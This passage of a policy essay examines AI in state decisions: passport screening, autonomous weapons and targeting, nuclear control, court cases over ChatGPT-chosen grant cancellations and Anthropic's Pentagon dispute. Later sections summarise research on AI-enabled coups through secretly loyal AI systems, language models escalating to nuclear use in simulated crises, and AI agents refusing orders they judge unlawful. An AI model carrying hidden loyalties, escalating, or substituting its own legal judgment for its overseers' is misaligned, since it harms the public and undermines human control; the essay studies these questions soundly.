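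She has little chance of disputing the system's reliability at any stage. If the letter does not mention AI, she has no reason to ask about it, and the special advocate may not know about it either. At least in the closed hearing, the ministry should therefore have to disclose the system's role, its test results, and how often the people it flags turn out to be harmless. Secrecy is a weak objection, since everyone there is a judge or has security clearance.

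The ministry should also have to state a case against her that does not depend on the score. An official could use the score to decide which files to read first, but would then have to identify the messages or meetings that justify taking her passport. If the official found none, she would keep it. Some dangerous people would keep their passports under this rule, because a system may detect a real pattern that nobody can put into words. That loss is easier to accept with mass screening, since most of the people flagged would be harmless.

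The ministry would also have to keep her file as it was on the day of the decision, along with the exact version of the software and the instructions officials gave it, so that the special advocate could test the system on that file. If engineers have retrained the system by the time her case reaches court, running it again may produce a different score, and nobody will be able to establish what happened.

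## Defence decisions and the use of force

A death from a mistaken missile strike cannot be undone, whereas the citizen in the passport example can dispute the cancellation and may get her passport back. For more than 40 years, armed forces have nevertheless let machines decide when to fire, because some attacks arrive before a person could decide how to respond.

### Five kinds of decision

Defence decisions differ so much in speed and consequences that an argument for delegating one to AI may not apply to another. The times in the table are approximate.

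| Decision | Time available | What an error costs | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds to a few minutes | The missile gets through, or the defenders shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft | Not if anyone was aboard |
| Defending a computer network | Less than a second to hours | The attacker gets in, or the defender cuts off its own hospitals | Usually, by reconnecting them |
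| Choosing targets | Minutes for a vehicle, weeks for a building | The wrong people or the wrong building go on the list | Yes, until somebody attacks |
| Launching an attack | Minutes to months | Civilians die, or soldiers die because help came late | No |
| Using nuclear weapons | Perhaps ten minutes after a warning of attack, otherwise days | Possibly millions of lives | No |

Defending a state's own network against cyber attack is the easiest of these to delegate, because it is very fast and most mistakes last only until somebody reconnects the network. Striking back at the attacking computers is riskier, because the software may disable a clinic in a third country if the attacker had hijacked the clinic's computers. Speed alone cannot justify delegation, since nuclear decisions can also be fast and few people conclude that software should make them.

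### The argument from speed

Supporters of delegation reason that a state has a duty to protect its people and that some attacks happen too fast for humans to react. Against such attacks, they argue, the state can fulfil that duty only if somebody authorises the response in advance and a machine carries it out.

A ship under missile attack shows why this is persuasive. Suppose its radar first detects four missiles 27 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second. The crew has 30 seconds before they hit. If an operator needs ten seconds to confirm each target, the missiles hit just as the operator confirms the third, leaving no time for an interceptor to reach it. A rule that a human must approve each shot would protect nobody here, not even the enemy, because the interceptors destroy only missiles.

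The captain who switches on the automatic mode still makes a decision. It resembles a legislature's decision to adopt a general rule, with the same weakness that nobody considers the individual case. That matters little as long as every target really is a missile, since a missile has no personal circumstances to weigh. The captain can also limit the automatic mode to one stretch of sea and a few hours, watch the system, and stop it.

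Planned strikes usually leave time for human checks, since a commander planning to bomb a headquarters that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually wait an hour while somebody finds out who is inside. Yet American doctrine now applies the argument from speed to targeting in general. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without telling the public. The revised text describes a future move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

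Some targets do require quick decisions. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and an army that takes an hour over every such target will lose people to the next salvo. But much of the time pressure in targeting comes from the attacker's own plans. Staff who must approve 1,000 targets a day have little time for each because someone decided to attack that many, much as mass screening created the ministry's pile of passport files.

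In May the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, gave a harder example, reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The planned Golden Dome defence system would include interceptors in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. Officials would not have time to meet, but a rocket that has just left the ground could also be carrying a satellite, and shooting it down might start the war that the system is meant to prevent. The case for delegating decisions because machines are faster depends on the machine being able to recognise an attack, and here it would have to do so soon after launch.

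Delay can be dangerous even in defence against cheap drones, because people can die while a base waits for permission. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of September 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sensibly told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memorandum also asks lawyers to finish reviewing each counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. The legal review need not be quick just because a drone may arrive within a minute.

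### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can run almost entirely by itself. Its use in Iraq in 2003 is the best historical test of the argument for delegating defence decisions to machines because they act faster than people. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

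In the Tornado's case, a human crew fired. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's friend-or-foe identification was not working, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

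The second shootdown involved even less of a decision. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft American policy on autonomous weapons, recounts that the operators were tracking what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without an order to shoot.

The US Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which had not come. Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. A system that mistook only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

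Patriot batteries did intercept missiles that people could hardly have stopped unaided, which supports the argument from speed. But commanders had in effect given the system authority to deal with heavy missile attack, and they left it in force when most of what was flying was friendly aircraft. Authority given in advance therefore needs conditions that can end it, such as a limit on the number of friendly aircraft nearby. Adding a human would not have been enough, because the battery that shot down the Tornado already had a human operator, who lacked the information to overrule the machine.

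### What the law of armed conflict asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives such as an arms depot. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

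That last rule is also called proportionality, but it demands much less than the constitutional test. To take away a passport, the ministry has to show that this particular citizen is dangerous and that nothing milder would work, and then weigh the harm to her. An army may bomb enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks without showing that any of them is dangerous. On the prevailing view, it need not try to capture them first, and it has to weigh only the harm to civilians, not the harm to the soldiers. If the citizen reached the armed group and fought for it, a state at war with the group could lawfully kill her on less individual evidence than her own government needed to take away her passport.

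Some targeting work is easier to delegate to AI than the rest. Whether an object is a tank has a definite answer, and the law does not require anyone to consider the driver's family circumstances. It is much harder to tell whether a woman in a combatants' camp is a fighter or a cook, though her life may depend on it.

There is no set of correct answers for judging whether civilian harm is "excessive". Software might estimate that an attack on a command post would kill three civilians, but whether three is too many depends on the post's military value that day, which may change when the enemy withdraws. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), states that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons". The people who use a weapon, rather than the weapon itself, must determine whether a target is lawful. The manual adds that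 they may need to take greater precautions when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in such weapons was therefore a restriction that the directive does not itself impose.

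Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Designers must test each weapon against adversaries who adapt to it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. The Pentagon requires a new review after any substantial change to the algorithm, mission, environment or type of target, even if the operator's role stays the same.

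Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested and comply with the law of war. The most important exemption covers systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. An operator must supervise these systems, and they may select only "materiel targets" (equipment). This exemption closely follows the argument from speed. A second exemption, for defending unmanned vehicles and vessels, is harder to justify on the same ground because the state's duty to protect its people does not extend to a drone. Limiting targets to materiel also protects people less than it seems to, since an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

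The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing definitions but update them.

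In a White House memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also rescinded Biden's rules on security uses of AI. Michael had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to be public. The administration has asked Congress to raise the budget of its autonomous-warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

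Congress's auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects to see how they follow its existing guidelines on responsible AI, KJZZ reports. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage.

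The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the duty of human judgment into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, completed on 10 June, would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

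The requirement to keep records may prove the most useful part, because investigators cannot assess a person's judgment without knowing what the machine showed them. Its prospects are uncertain. The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed a week earlier, as MeriTalk reported.

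### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-known American software for choosing targets is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines images and signals from drones, radar and satellites with written reports, and marks possible targets for people to approve. Banner and Backbone cites reporting by The Intercept that the goal of a 2024 military exercise was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each operator, which implies about 20 operators. An operator could confirm in 72 seconds that a picture shows a rocket launcher, but could hardly establish that nobody lives behind it.

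There is little evidence that software such as Maven protects civilians. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces in Somalia in the two years before Maven was introduced there and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. But the United States loosened its targeting rules in the same period and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, so the figures cannot show what effect Maven had.

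On 28 February 2026 a missile destroyed an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them schoolchildren. The United States has not acknowledged the strike, although the Pentagon announced an investigation. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether AI helped to select the school. The legal scholar Diane Marie Amann and her co-authors wrote in Just Security that AI "appears to be at play", and called for an investigation of its role. Their article does not establish that Maven or any other system proposed the target, or what it showed the people who approved the attack. They also cite Bloomberg's report that about three dozen people took part in the decision, and that investigators found they were highly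 confident throughout that the building was military. Some evidence suggests that people relied on targeting data years out of date, and that commanders went ahead despite warnings in the database. The Pentagon has not published its review.

If the account of old data is right, the mistake could have happened without AI, and adding more people did not prevent it. Three dozen people who trust the same outdated record provide little more protection than one. Software could have made this worse by presenting the record as current, or better by detecting children in recent satellite pictures. Only the unpublished records could show whether it did either. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may also be true of Minab, but it would not explain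 what went wrong there.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States has said several times that humans will control the use of its nuclear weapons. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress then made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

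Biden's 2024 framework for security AI forbade agencies to remove the human from these actions, but Trump's June memorandum replaced it. The memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex may. The Senate committee's bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

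The bill is also narrower than the 2022 promise, which covered the information that reaches the president. This matters because a president who sees an attack on a screen and has ten minutes to respond may have little left to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. A ban on automatic launch would not have helped if Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine.

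### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models would do in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

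At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline, which is a problem for proposals to delegate specifically those decisions that have deadlines.

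However, Payne ran only 21 games, and the models were playing to win a confrontation with no real lives at stake. He also did not have people play the same games. In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare people with models. They gave 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate teams of players. People and models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The simulated players also agreed with one another too readily.

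Models also differ in how often they recommend escalation. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues put 400 expert-written scenarios to seven models for the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The models gave single answers to written scenarios, so the results do not show how a crisis would unfold.

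All of these models are out of date, and the results cannot predict what their successors would do. But the results do show that a ministry could become more or less inclined towards war by switching software supplier or mentioning a deadline in the instructions. A defence ministry that lets a model draft options for a crisis should at least run the same crisis through several models, with different wording, before anyone relies on the draft.

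### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. In September 2026 its expert group adopted a final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements for a possible agreement. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with them.

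Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The major military powers argue that existing law is sufficient. Campaigners had asked for a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The convention under which the talks were held works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision.

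Early on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (2026) reports that the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while acknowledging that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

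The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. "It’s not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," its official Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Such a treaty could still allow automatic missile defence, where the argument for relying on machine speed is strongest.

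The UN describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks a target without intervention by a human operator. That description might not cover software like Maven. A system that proposes 1,000 targets an hour to people who approve them falls outside it, even if nobody has time to read the files.

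## Who answers for the decision, and who can refuse to carry it out

If software proposes a target and an officer approves it without having time to read the file, it is hard to say who is responsible for a mistake, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Legal liability means a court can order somebody to undo a decision or pay for the harm. Political accountability means an office-holder has to explain the decision to a parliament or to voters, who can remove them from office. Moral blame belongs to someone who acted wrongly and had no good excuse.

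The duty to correct a decision, the duty to answer for it and the blame for it can fall on different people or institutions. Suppose the citizen in the passport example wrote to the ministry about the insulin, and an official threw the letter away. A court could order the ministry to return her passport, and Parliament could question the minister, but the official would be to blame.

### The responsibility gap

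In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
2. What a learning system does depends on what it has learned, so neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control each output.
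3. When the system causes harm, its makers and users are therefore not to blame.
4. Blaming the system makes no sense, because nobody can punish software.
5. So nobody is to blame.
6. Sparrow adds that it is wrong to kill in war unless somebody can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

The argument is mainly about blame. Parliament could make the ministry liable for every wrongful cancellation regardless of fault, and a minister is accountable simply by holding the office.

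The first premise is too strong, even for blame. A driver who sets out with worn brakes and hits someone is to blame because she could foresee that kind of accident, even though she could not foresee whom she would hit. The second premise is true of single outputs but not of error rates. A ministry that has tested its system may know that it will wrongly cancel about 40 passports in every 1,000 cases, without knowing whose. Critics of the argument therefore reply that whoever chose to deploy the system answers for what it does.

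Sparrow considered this reply and thought it unfair to blame a commander for the choices of a truly autonomous weapon. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control and are too young to be blamed themselves. The comparison seems to weaken his argument, since most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle.

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a wrong decision. Suppose a ministry tested its AI system carefully, nobody could have built a better one, and the security gain justified the expected errors. A citizen may then lose her passport by mistake even though nobody acted wrongly, just as a patient may die although the surgeon did everything right. The ministry would still owe her the passport and compensation.

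### The humanities grants and ChatGPT

A court considered a version of the reply in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided in New York in May 2026. In April 2025 the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, made by the endowment (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government chose which grants to cancel.

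Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated the grants for any connection with it. Fox pasted short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked as having no connection into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, did not know what definition ChatGPT was using, and never looked at the grant applications.

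ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to exhibit a skeleton in an "inclusive" way, and for the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. It also answered yes for a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel. By the judge's count, the government cancelled 1,057 grants solely because of their supposed connection with DEI. It cancelled others because the Biden administration had awarded them.

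In court the government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon wrote that AI output is not the act of an "independent, intervening actor" and becomes the government's own once the government adopts it.

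She held that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports.

This strongly supports holding the deployer legally liable, but it was an easy case. Anyone asking whether a project relates "at all" to a broad, undefined idea should expect far too many positive answers. Fox also testified that he agreed with several of the results, including the one on a project about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. The responsibility gap that worried Matthias did not arise, because the people using the system could foresee what it would do and approved of it.

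Political accountability worked much less well. By law the NEH's chair decides on grants, and the cancellation letters had acting chair Michael McDonald's name on them. But DOGE staff had written and sent them, and McDonald testified that he did not know ChatGPT had been used. DOGE formally ceased to exist on 4 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall* (2026). Congress can still question McDonald, but he did not make the decision.

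### When nobody wrote it down

The plaintiffs could prove this because Fox had typed his question and saved the answers. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Jordan Ascher (2026) points out that such clear evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

Even in this case, the use of AI nearly stayed hidden. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After the judge ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more. McMahon had found on the early record that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority, but they won on that point on the full record.

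Suppose a security service trains a system on past passport cases, and the system learns to rate people with relatives in certain countries as more dangerous. Nobody told it to do this, so a lawyer would find no prompt containing the instruction. American constitutional law generally requires proof of a discriminatory purpose when a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than others. A citizen rated this way could therefore lose her equal-protection claim even if the system treated her as unfairly as ChatGPT treated the grants. If the file is also secret, she may never learn that a system was used.

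Holding whoever deployed the system responsible helps a person challenging a decision only if she can find out who that was and what they did. A legislature could help by making a named official responsible for approving each system and keeping its records. If the ministry could not produce the records, the court would assume that they supported her case. The government would then have a reason to keep good records, whereas at present a missing record can protect it.

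### Officials who can refuse

Courts usually examine a decision after it has done harm, but officials can sometimes stop it beforehand. Suppose a minister wants to cancel the passports of 300 journalists who have criticised the government. Officials have to draw up the list, write the letters, update the border database and stop the journalists at the airport. Any of them can refuse, ask for the order in writing, work slowly until a court steps in, or tell a newspaper.

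A large number of officials is a real obstacle to an unlawful order, even if each is unlikely to report it. If the order needs 200 officials and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If software replaces all but ten of them, the chance falls to about 10%. This assumes that officials decide independently, and in practice fear or loyalty may keep a whole department quiet. But 200 copies of the same AI model are even less independent, because if one copy carries out the order, the others probably will too.

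Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked quickly so that government employees would not be "dragging their feet on cancellations". McDonald objected to Fox in writing that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and sent the letters from an address outside the agency.

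McDonald lost the power to stop the cancellations because DOGE could send the letters without him. ChatGPT mattered less. It made it easier to bypass the NEH's staff by letting two men with no experience of grants sort more than 1,100 descriptions, but at three minutes each, they could have read them all themselves in about 60 hours.

Officials' ability to refuse orders is an imperfect check. They can use it to obstruct a lawful programme that people voted for, and officials have carried out some of the worst orders in history with little protest. The best argument for keeping this check is that it works against orders so extreme that someone will refuse them even in a normally obedient workforce.

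Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen if a leader no longer needed a human workforce. It identifies three dangers. Institutional leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems. A few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that help in seizing power, such as planning or cyber attack. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and established democracies are not immune.

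The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, so it does not show that a passport system brings a coup closer. Soldiers and police would also still have to do much of the physical work, though the amount can shrink. For example, an electronic border gate that reads the passport database will keep the journalists in the country without any officer stopping them.

To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, one company might refuse an order that another accepts, but two or three models still provide far fewer independent checks than 200 officials.

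### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another remedy is to build the refusal into the software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to the state, saying that before a government entrusts power to such agents, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when somebody instructs them not to. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines the standard as strict compliance with a defined set of human rules, which the system should interpret as lawyers would and treat as if they applied to it as they do to a person.

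An agent of this kind would refuse to cancel the 300 passports if the law plainly did not allow it. It would also be harder to intimidate than an official with a mortgage and a family.

The objection is that an AI which refuses a lawful government's orders is itself a constitutional problem. In a democracy, voters choose the government and courts decide whether its orders are legal. If the AI decides that before the courts do, its unelected developers in practice have a say in what the state may do. An official who wrongly refuses an order delays one case, and a superior can give the work to a colleague, but a model that wrongly refuses may stop the work in every office at once, possibly during a war.

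The law is also often uncertain. In the NEH case, the judge took a more favourable view of the claim about DOGE's authority once she had the full record. An agent that had to send the letters in April 2025 would have known less than she did. The problem is worst where the law is vague, because broad discretion makes power easy to abuse and gives a law-following system the least guidance. A minister could say that the journalists' work falls under "undesirable activities", and the agent would have to decide whether that was a permissible reading or an abuse.

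A narrower design, in which the agent refuses only clearly unlawful orders, addresses part of the objection. Many countries apply roughly this standard to soldiers. The agent would refuse openly, sabotage nothing, and comply once a court had found the order lawful. Officials could still carry out the order themselves, so a refusal would return the decision to people who could also refuse, much as before the ministry had any software. This works only if the ministry still has enough people to do the job.

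Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal precedents, including one in Spain, for the proposal's central idea of giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. But the paper questions whether it is technically feasible to make them obey the law. A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a model that cites a statute when it refuses may have refused for some other reason. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article a first step that leaves many important questions open.

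### Who controls the instructions

Several groups of people affect what an AI agent will refuse. The developer trains it, the supplier's contract sets conditions for its use, the ministry's engineers write standing instructions, and an official types the request. In the NEH case, one sentence from one person determined how the system judged more than a thousand projects.

A minister who wants 200 officials to apply a harsher standard has to tell all of them, and one may object or keep a copy of the memo. If an AI agent applies the standard instead, an engineer can change a line in its standing instructions in a minute, and no official needs to know. Ministries could require a second person to approve such changes and could automatically send a copy of each change to an inspector outside the minister's control. These precautions would not reveal a loyalty that somebody had trained into the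 model, so inspectors would also have to test how it behaves.

The developer and the government may also disagree about who should set the limits, as Anthropic and the Pentagon have since the autumn of 2025.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for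 autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not give in within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use emergency legislation to force it to provide its services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

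Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled largely in its favour. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might commit sabotage. But she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

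On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the other law.

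The two courts emphasised different kinds of limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the ban on the two uses was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court focused on limits that the company trains into Claude. Suppliers who rely on contracts to restrain a secretive government may not notice when it breaks them. Limits trained into the model are harder to evade, which also gives the supplier more control over the state.

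Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Samuel Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have decided by early December, so the September ruling stands.

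### Private limits on public power

Under principles OpenAI published on 8 July 2026, its Pentagon contracts do not allow the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

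If the passport ministry bought its system on these terms, it could hardly let the system cancel passports by itself. The terms might still allow the system to decide and an official to approve the result in 90 seconds, depending on what "automated" means. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon has accepted limits on both of the issues it broke with Anthropic over. The two companies' terms may differ in ways the public cannot see, but the Pentagon evidently does not object to every written limit.

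Supporters of company-imposed limits on government use of AI can argue that a company's refusal serves some of the same purposes as a conscientious official's. The company may know better than its customer where a model fails, and it can act before a legislature has responded to the technology. Its refusal is also public, so voters learn that the government wanted something a supplier thought dangerous.

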